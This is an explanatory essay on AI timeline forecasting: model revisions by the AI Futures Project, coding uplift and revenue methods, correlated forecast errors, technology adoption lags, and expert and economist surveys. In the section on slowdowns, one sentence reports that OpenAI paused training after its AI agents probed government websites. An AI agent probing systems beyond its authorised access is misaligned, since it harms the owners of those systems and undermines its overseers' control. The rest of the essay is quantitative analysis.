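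The model extends the trend in task horizon at 80% success up to the horizon an AC would need, which is a guess. It then calculates how much effective compute would produce that horizon and simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that amount. Progress slows if chips, money or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI does more of the research. Each run draws different values for the uncertain parameters, and the runs together give a distribution of dates.

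With Lifland's median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth, the old model dated the superhuman coder to January 2027. The new one gave December 2031 for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the task-horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | 2 years later |
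| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments, not only labour | 1 year later |

The group attributes its later date more to better modelling than to new evidence. The old model inadvertently assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as the easy discoveries run out. A bug also made AI's contribution to research rise too fast in the years before the milestone.

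*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that three months later Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to METR's revised measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He cut the task length he thought an AC would need, from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

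If ten doublings remain, shortening each by 1.5 months brings the date forward by roughly 15 months. Cutting the required task length from 3 years to 1 removes 1.6 doublings, or about another 6 months at the new pace. The total of 21 months is close to the actual shift of about a year and a half. Both effects are smaller in the actual forecasting model, because it lets the doublings speed up. The doubling time came from measurements, with some judgment. The required task length was Kokotajlo's opinion, and he changed it after seeing what one new AI model could do.

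### Three routes to one milestone

The required task length is the weakest part of the model. Kokotajlo has wondered whether handling one-month tasks with 80% success might be enough for an AC, or whether it would need to handle tasks of 100 years. If task length doubles every 4 months, the longer requirement would be met almost three and a half years after the shorter one.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate how far away the AC is. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which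 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the AC in May 2028.

An error in the uplift the AC needs matters much less here, since needing 32 instead of 20 delays it by only three and a half months. The main difficulty is estimating today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because the people who expected most from AI were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated about 4. With the other two parameters unchanged, an uplift of 4 today puts the AC's arrival in September 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 puts it in spring 2030.

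The speed of the trend is just as hard to measure. Results from surveys of Anthropic staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of 2 months. But the earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the company's usual trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for Mythos Preview being above trend and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

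In the other new method, the group relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The group then guesses how much the company will be earning when it has an AC, and reads off the corresponding score and date. This connects the forecast to something that customers pay for, but nobody knows what revenue an AC would bring in, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers.

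The three authors combined the methods with their own weights and then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. These were their forecasts for the AC in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

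All three work together and use the same model, but their medians are more than two years apart. The early ends of their 80% intervals are within five months of each other, while the late ends are 40 years apart. They largely agree about how soon the AC could come if everything goes well for AI developers, but disagree far more about how long it could take if something goes wrong, such as a shortage of data or a mistake in the model.

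### What separates early dates from late ones

Outside this group the medians are much further apart. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definitions. Ege Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work is 2045, although he helped build Epoch AI's GATE, another successor to Cotra's model, which gives 2034 for AGI with its median parameters.

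Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that Erdil and Lifland disagree about how well benchmarks represent progress towards AI that can do all human work, rather than about how fast scores will rise. If benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes jobs hard, AI can improve on them exactly as Lifland expects without moving Erdil's later date much. More data on the same benchmarks wouldn't settle this disagreement.

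The forecast year also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth, with his other parameters unchanged, moved his forecast for the AC from 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of 4 months gave 2030. METR's measurements cover a few years, which makes it hard to tell a gradual upward bend from a temporary burst of fast progress, so forecasters have to choose between them largely on theory.

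Another crux is how much research speeds up when AI speeds up only part of it. In a July 2026 note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) used an economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, and pointed out that the AI Futures Project assumes something similar for labour and computing power. It is

research output = (code produced)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spend coding. Suppose β is one half, AI makes coding 4 times faster, and it doesn't help with anything else. Research then goes 4^½, or 2, times as fast.

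Now suppose that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers spend the time they save on whichever is holding them up. The speed-up is 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5), or 1.6. With noisy data it would be hard to tell 1.6 from 2. But if coding becomes 100 times faster, the first formula gives a speed-up of 10, while the second gives about 1.98 and can never reach 2. Two models can therefore fit present data about equally well and still give very different dates for anything that depends on automated research.

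In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues for something closer to the second picture. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, so many AI researchers sharing the same computers would soon slow each other down. The AI Futures Model also includes this limit, which is one reason its dates were later than the old model's. The disagreement is over how tight the limit is.

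Computing power may grow more slowly as companies run short of chips, electricity or investors. A slowdown would have little effect on a forecast of 2028, because companies have already ordered many of the chips, but it can add decades to a later forecast. If effective compute still has to grow a thousandfold, that takes 3 years at tenfold a year but 10 years at twofold. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives slower growth in computing power and staff as one reason why bad news for AI progress could make it less certain of the date, by spreading the remaining probability over more years. It is also wary of its own late dates, because as a rule of thumb it expects a trend to last about as long as it has lasted so far. It would not confidently extend METR's trend for 30 years, although some of its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

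### The November 2026 update

An early test of the model came when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

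They responded by forecasting a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now thought it would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

Several methods gave different dates from much the same evidence. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Using only the simulated runs of the authors' August model that had a speed-up of 1.7 in November gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the acceleration in those runs was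 less abrupt.

The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from the small minority of runs that happened to match a surprising observation. Those runs are the right ones to use if the model was sound and the observation was merely unlikely, but if the model was wrong, they may match for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what follows. The authors looked for the cause of the failure but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

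The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to this step in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), pointing out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates usually doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else, since developers would need data from many fields outside AI. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, less of it came from AI than the update assumes.

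### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The update gives a conditional forecast, which applies only "if nobody slows down". The AI Futures Project did not explicitly adopt this kind of condition until August 2026. Before then, its documentation implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns for non-technical reasons, such as government intervention, but some of its authors assumed there would be none. Some of the earlier differences between their medians may therefore have arisen because they were answering different questions.

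To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs the chance of a slowdown and a forecast for that case. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Anyone who repeats the 50% without its condition overstates the milestone's chance, even if the model is perfect.

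By then, slowdowns were happening in practice. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks in August it paused some of the training that prepares its models for release, and that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, and Zvi's *AI #197* calls it the latest frontier model.

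A two-week pause would hardly affect the dates in this section, because two weeks is only about a tenth of a doubling at METR's middle doubling time of 131 days. If every company stopped for two weeks, later milestones would come about two weeks later, or less if new chips kept arriving. If only one company stopped, a close competitor might still reach the milestone on the original date. A lasting limit on computing power would matter more, because it would lower the growth rate.

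Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how dates would change under different policies, so that decision-makers can see what their choices would do. But forecasts become harder to check if decision-makers act on them. The November update, for example, argues for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one and the SAR arrived in 2035, nobody could say whether the forecast of 2027 had been right.

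### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

In August 2026, the task-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. But the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the methods all fed into the same model of computing power and automated research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland looked at the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his own.

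The cost of shared assumptions is easy to calculate. If n models have typical errors of σ years and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the dates from three models with typical errors of 5 years reduces the typical error to 2.9 years if the errors are independent, but only to 4.7 years if their correlation is 0.8. With that correlation, even averaging a thousand such models would leave a typical error of about 4.5 years. The three dates would usually differ by only a few years, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. This would make the models look more precise than they are, because an error they all share moves every date together and doesn't widen the spread.

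Forecasters can share evidence as well as assumptions. In November 2026, many people moved their dates earlier, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. If ten forecasters moved their dates because of that report, they were all responding to the same piece of evidence. The people who moved their dates didn't all move them equally far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the SAR has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

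Climate models have the same weakness, even though many separate teams build them. Hawkins and Sutton used an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the models that happened to exist rather than a set chosen to cover every possibility. They warned that these models didn't seem to include the full range consistent with past observations. A later working paper, *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation*, likewise concludes that existing methods "underestimate uncertainty through limited exploration of model error". AI forecasters have far fewer models to compare, and several of those are based on Cotra's or depend on METR's task horizon.

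The AI Futures Project's revisions suggest how much uncertainty a model can leave out. In December 2025, the project concluded that its first model's dates had been several years too early, mainly because of how it had modelled AI's effect on research. Eleven months later, it concluded that the replacement model had underestimated the same effect.

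## From a working system to an effect on the economy

Most of the forecasts so far are about capability. A student choosing a profession or a government planning its pensions needs to know when employers will use AI widely enough to change how many people they hire. Forecasting that date means predicting both how fast AI will improve and how fast organisations will change, and METR's measurements help only with the first.

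### The steps after capability

An AI system that succeeds half the time at hour-long tasks may save an employer very little. Suppose the system costs nothing to run, a person needs 20 minutes to check each result, and she does the whole task herself when the result is wrong. At 50% success she spends an average of 50 minutes per task (20 + 0.5 × 60) and saves 10. At 80% she saves 28 minutes, and at 99% she saves 39. If checking took more than half an hour, she would spend more time using the 50% system than doing the tasks herself.

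Definitions of capability differ in how much a system may cost to run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If costs halved every year, a system at that limit would take another 2.3 years to become as cheap as a person. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, told forecasters to count an ability as achieved only when AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Capability dates forecast under this rule therefore already include part of the adoption lag.

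A firm then has to connect the system to its records, decide what the system may do without permission, and train staff. It may have to reorganise the work around the system, which usually takes longer than installing it. In some industries a regulator must approve the product, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes. For example, before a hospital lets an AI read scans on its own, it needs to know who is liable if the AI misses a tumour.

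How long all this takes depends on how much of it can happen at once. Suppose there are five steps, each with a constant chance of finishing in any month and an average length of two years. If they run one after another, they take 10 years on average. If they all start together and don't depend on each other, the last one finishes on average after 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 4.6 years.

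Economists may not see AI's effect on growth until years after it begins. Suppose a country's annual growth rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. The average of m years then has a standard error of 1.5/√m points. If AI adds one point to growth, the increase reaches twice the standard error only after 9 years. If AI adds half a point, it takes 36 years. Both figures assume that economists know what growth would have been without AI.

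Data on particular occupations can reveal an effect sooner, but researchers may still disagree about its cause. Karger and colleagues describe an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't clearly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. So researchers still disagree about whether AI has begun to affect young workers.

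### Adding the lag to the date

The simplest model is

date of wide use = capability date + adoption lag

If C is the uncertain capability date, L is the adoption lag, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of the total = variance of C + variance of L + 2ρ × (standard deviation of C) × (standard deviation of L)

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 years for the capability date and 8 years for the lag. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, the results are:

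| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.0 years | 18 years |
| 0 | 9.4 years | 24 years |
| 0.5 | 11.4 years | 29 years |

If the capability date and the lag are uncorrelated, a perfect forecast of the capability date would reduce the standard deviation only from 9.4 years to 8, while halving the uncertainty about the lag would reduce it to 6.4. Yet AI forecasters have put far more work into the capability date.

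The two waits would be positively correlated if the same thing lengthened or shortened both. A shortage of chips, for example, would delay the training of a capable system and then make it expensive to run for millions of users. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment, so fast progress might shorten both waits.

The correlation between the capability date and the lag would be negative if a late date gave organisations time to prepare. They might spend the extra years tidying their data, settling questions of liability and learning to use weaker systems. If capability came early, it would reach firms that weren't ready, and the lag would be longer. There are too few past cases of AI to estimate which effect is stronger.

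The average total wait is the sum of the two average waits, whether or not the waits are correlated, but the median total is generally not the sum of the two medians. If the waits are independent and each follows the lognormal distribution from the first section, with a median of 10 years, the median total is about 24.5 years, because a long delay in either wait is enough to make the total long. A forecaster who holds these beliefs but adds the two medians will estimate 20 years, about 4.5 years less than her own beliefs imply.

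### How long earlier technologies took

The best-known case is the electrification of American factories. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1884. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that they provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive in 1899 and took about another two decades to reach half. The share then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The adoption lag was therefore more than 15 years to reach 5%, about 35 years to reach half and about 45 years to reach nearly 80%.

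Productivity took just as long to respond. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to factories built for steam or water power, which still worked and which their owners could not profitably replace. Many owners added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines. The larger savings came when firms built new plants and gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

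The date of the surge also depended on events largely unrelated to motors. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914 to 1917, partly because political changes let utilities build large regional networks. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the combination of cheap power and expensive labour made the 1920s exceptional. Someone forecasting from the performance of motors in 1900 could not have accounted for either change.

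*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. It estimated these lags from the way use grows, since growth is fastest soon after a technology arrives and then slows. For merchant ships with steam or other engines, the paper's 2008 working version estimates that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, in 1901 in Japan and in 1959 in Nigeria.

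Their lag runs from a technology's invention to a country's first real use of it, and wide use comes later still, so it isn't quite the adoption lag of an AI forecast. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they use them.

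The lags also vary widely. In the 2008 version, the average is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. Differences between technologies explain about two thirds of the variance, so a forecaster who knows the average lag for her technology but not how her country compares still faces a standard deviation of about 23 years. The 8 years in the earlier example looks small by comparison, although a forecast for the United States alone would be less uncertain than one for a country picked at random.

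#### Have the lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. If it also applied within AI, a capability that arrived 10 years later would have a lag 4.3 years shorter. With standard deviations of 5 years for arrival and 8 years for the lag, that implies a correlation of −0.43 × 5/8, or about −0.27, and a total standard deviation of 8.2 years. This is speculative because the trend comes from comparing different technologies, such as ships, telephones and computers, rather than versions of one technology, but it gives a starting value for the correlation.

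Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag in the extended data is 41 years. The lag is 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But it is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric vehicles, although both are newer than electricity.

The fastest part of this acceleration is hard to apply to AI. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by 5.7% with each later year of invention for technologies invented after 1990, compared with 0.9% for older ones. However, the only post-1990 technologies they include are 2G, 3G and 4G, successive versions of the same kind of network. Their data also end in 2023, so a network introduced in 2009 could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years.

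The length of the lag also depends on which invention date is chosen. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for electric vehicles from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype, though companies were selling electric cars around 1900. Measuring from then would add about 70 years. The lag for AI could likewise be measured from the first neural networks in the 1950s or from ChatGPT in 2022.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

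In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do by 2021 or 2026. His advice, however, made sense only if hospitals would need fewer radiologists by the time new students finished training, which for an American entering medical school in 2016 would be about 2025 or 2026.

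That market turned out to be very good. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training positions, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. By then, regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

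One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI did all of that work for free, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but the same number of radiologists if doctors ordered 56% more scans because they were cheaper. Forecasting employment therefore requires an estimate of demand for scans, which tests of an AI's accuracy can't provide.

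The car industry made several forecasts in the same year. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford planned to have a fully autonomous car in ride-hailing services by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years.

Tesla missed its date, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo came close to Ford's date, opening a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Zimmer's forecast was much further off, since people still drive nearly all Lyft's cars five years after the date he gave.

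The capability itself came in stages. A car that can drive in part of Phoenix may not be able to handle snow in Boston, and each new city may need mapping, permits and depots. Robotaxis that can go anywhere people can drive don't exist yet. Karger and colleagues include them in their scenario of moderate AI progress by 2030, and economists gave that scenario a 47% chance. A 2016 forecast that gave one date for self-driving would have combined several events with different dates.

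### Will AI spread more slowly or faster than this?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. Methods can improve quickly, but developers learn how a product fails partly by watching people use it, and they can't safely rush this where mistakes are dangerous. People and institutions also need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, and note that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

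The lag may be shorter for AI because it doesn't need many of the things that delayed electricity. Sarma and colleagues note that companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. A law firm can use AI without rebuilding its offices. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, just as new factories in the 1920s could do without the old shafts.

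Both sides can accept the history of electrification and still disagree about what caused the delay. If the main cause was the cost of replacing buildings and machines, AI should spread much faster than electricity did. If it was the time people needed to discover better ways of working, cheap distribution won't shorten the delay much. AI could speed up that discovery by proposing and testing new ways to organise work, but it would have to be good at managing people as well as writing code.

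### What the data from 2025 and 2026 show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In the autumn of 2025, about 10% said they used it in producing goods or services. When the Bureau asked instead about AI in any business function, the share rose to more than 17%, mostly because of the new wording. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that, with the question unchanged, the share rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. Changing the question therefore raised the share about as much as 14 months of actual growth would.

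If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% after 56 months, or 4.7 years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of a firm using the technology grow at a constant rate. Such a curve, fitted to the same two figures, reaches 50% in about 3.4 years. Rounding makes these dates uncertain, because a rise of "four points" could be anything from three to five, which gives a range of 3.7 to 6.2 years for the straight line alone. The share also includes firms where only one employee uses AI to draft advertisements.

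Revenue has grown faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 and more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to *The Business Times*. Customers presumably get something for their money, so revenue is better evidence of an economic effect than a count of users. But $40 billion is only a little over 0.1% of the American economy, and many of OpenAI's customers are outside the United States.

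In software, where AI agents are strongest, AI has increased coding more than it has increased finished products. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Before a release, someone still has to decide what to build, then review and test the code, and a release has little economic effect until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern.

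The lag need not last decades. Firms could buy access to AI far sooner than they could buy electric power, so the fast case is right about distribution. Firms have also had little time to reorganise around agents that can do long tasks, many of which appeared only in 2026. The figures show a short lag to first use and a gap between use and output, but not how long that gap will last.

### Forecasts of the economic effects

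The most detailed forecasts come from the survey Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They compared forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first with all possibilities in mind and then for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

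The median economist gave these forecasts. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, all possibilities | 2050, all possibilities | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity (five-year average) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
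| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, and they expected only modest growth even if it happened. In their written reasons, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. People who work in AI expected more growth in the rapid scenario, with a median of 5.3% for 2050.

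Economists' intervals for the rapid scenario are very wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives their 80% intervals for 2050 as 1.0% to 7.0% for GDP growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. So the typical economist saw a 10% chance that annual growth would be 1% or less two decades after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. Some thought mass departures from the workforce or social unrest could hold growth back.

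Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better capability forecasts would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement about the economy in 2050. However, the sample was small. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121, or about 2.5%, and the economists who took part were less experienced on average than those invited.

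Published economic models disagree at least as widely. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.5 to 1.3 points. At the other extreme, Korinek describes an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's separate panel of AI experts seems to expect larger changes. In spring 2026 the panel gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Its average rating was slightly lower nine months earlier. The panel's forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with the other survey, because a technology can change society a great deal without raising GDP growth much.

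These surveys mostly ask for a value in a given year, but their answers can be converted into dates. In the rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 is 25% larger than in the economists' main forecast. At 3.5% growth, the economy reaches the main forecast's 2050 size about six and a half years early, in 2043 or 2044.

The economists' forecasts can also be used to estimate when fewer than 60% of American adults will be working or looking for work, which last happened for a full year in the 1960s. A straight line between their medians for 2030 and 2050 gives a date of about 2037 when all possibilities are considered. In the rapid scenario, the share falls below 60% before 2030. Even in the slow scenario, it does so in about 2043, largely because the population is ageing. These dates come from medians, so they have no intervals of their own, and a fall below 60% in the 2030s wouldn't by itself show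 that AI was the cause.

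## What expert surveys measure

Most of the experts in the last section forecast economic values for 2030 and 2050. Surveys of AI researchers more often ask when a milestone will be reached, and news reports then give a single year as the experts' view. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts calculates the year it publishes from all the answers, so it may not be a year that any researcher gave. Some of the choices in that calculation can move the year by more than a decade.

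### From answers to a date

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is the largest of the four. The team invited researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of participants.

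The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability question). The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the fixed-year question). Each person supplied three points on a probability distribution over dates.

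The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are right-skewed curves for waiting times, and the first section's example of waiting for several random improvements follows one. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three points. Its cumulative probability also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens.

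Suppose a respondent answers the fixed-year question with 7%, 13% and 30%. A gamma curve fits these points almost exactly and reaches 50% after 97 years, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve. She gave no probability for any date more than 50 years away, and she may think that HLMI will probably never arrive.

Finally, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The next table does this for three imaginary respondents, each of whom thinks the yearly chance is constant:

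| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Respondent B | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Respondent C | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Average curve | 1.8 | 18 | 175 |

The average curve reaches 50% after 18 years, close to B's 20 and far below 42, the mean of the three 50% dates. A single very late answer therefore can't move the published date far. The ends of the curve are less robust, because three quarters of the probability at the 10% date comes from A and the 90% date depends almost entirely on C. Disagreement also widens the average curve, so that its 90% date is nearly 100 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with about 22 times for each respondent.

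### The results for 2023 and 2024

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 people about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 results were:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% dates moved earlier by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL between surveys only about 14 months apart. Measured from each survey, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, so both became a little over a third shorter. Both dates would have moved by roughly these amounts if researchers had decided that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

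That would also help explain why nearer dates hardly moved. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. If a six-year wait shrinks by a third between one year's survey and the next, the date also moves only one year earlier, from 2028 to 2027.

The form of the question affected the answers even more than the year of the survey. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of two forms. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Earlier surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

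One possible cause is that the form of the question influences the answer. Someone asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90% must assume that there is such a year, while someone asked for the chance within the next ten years can simply give a low number.

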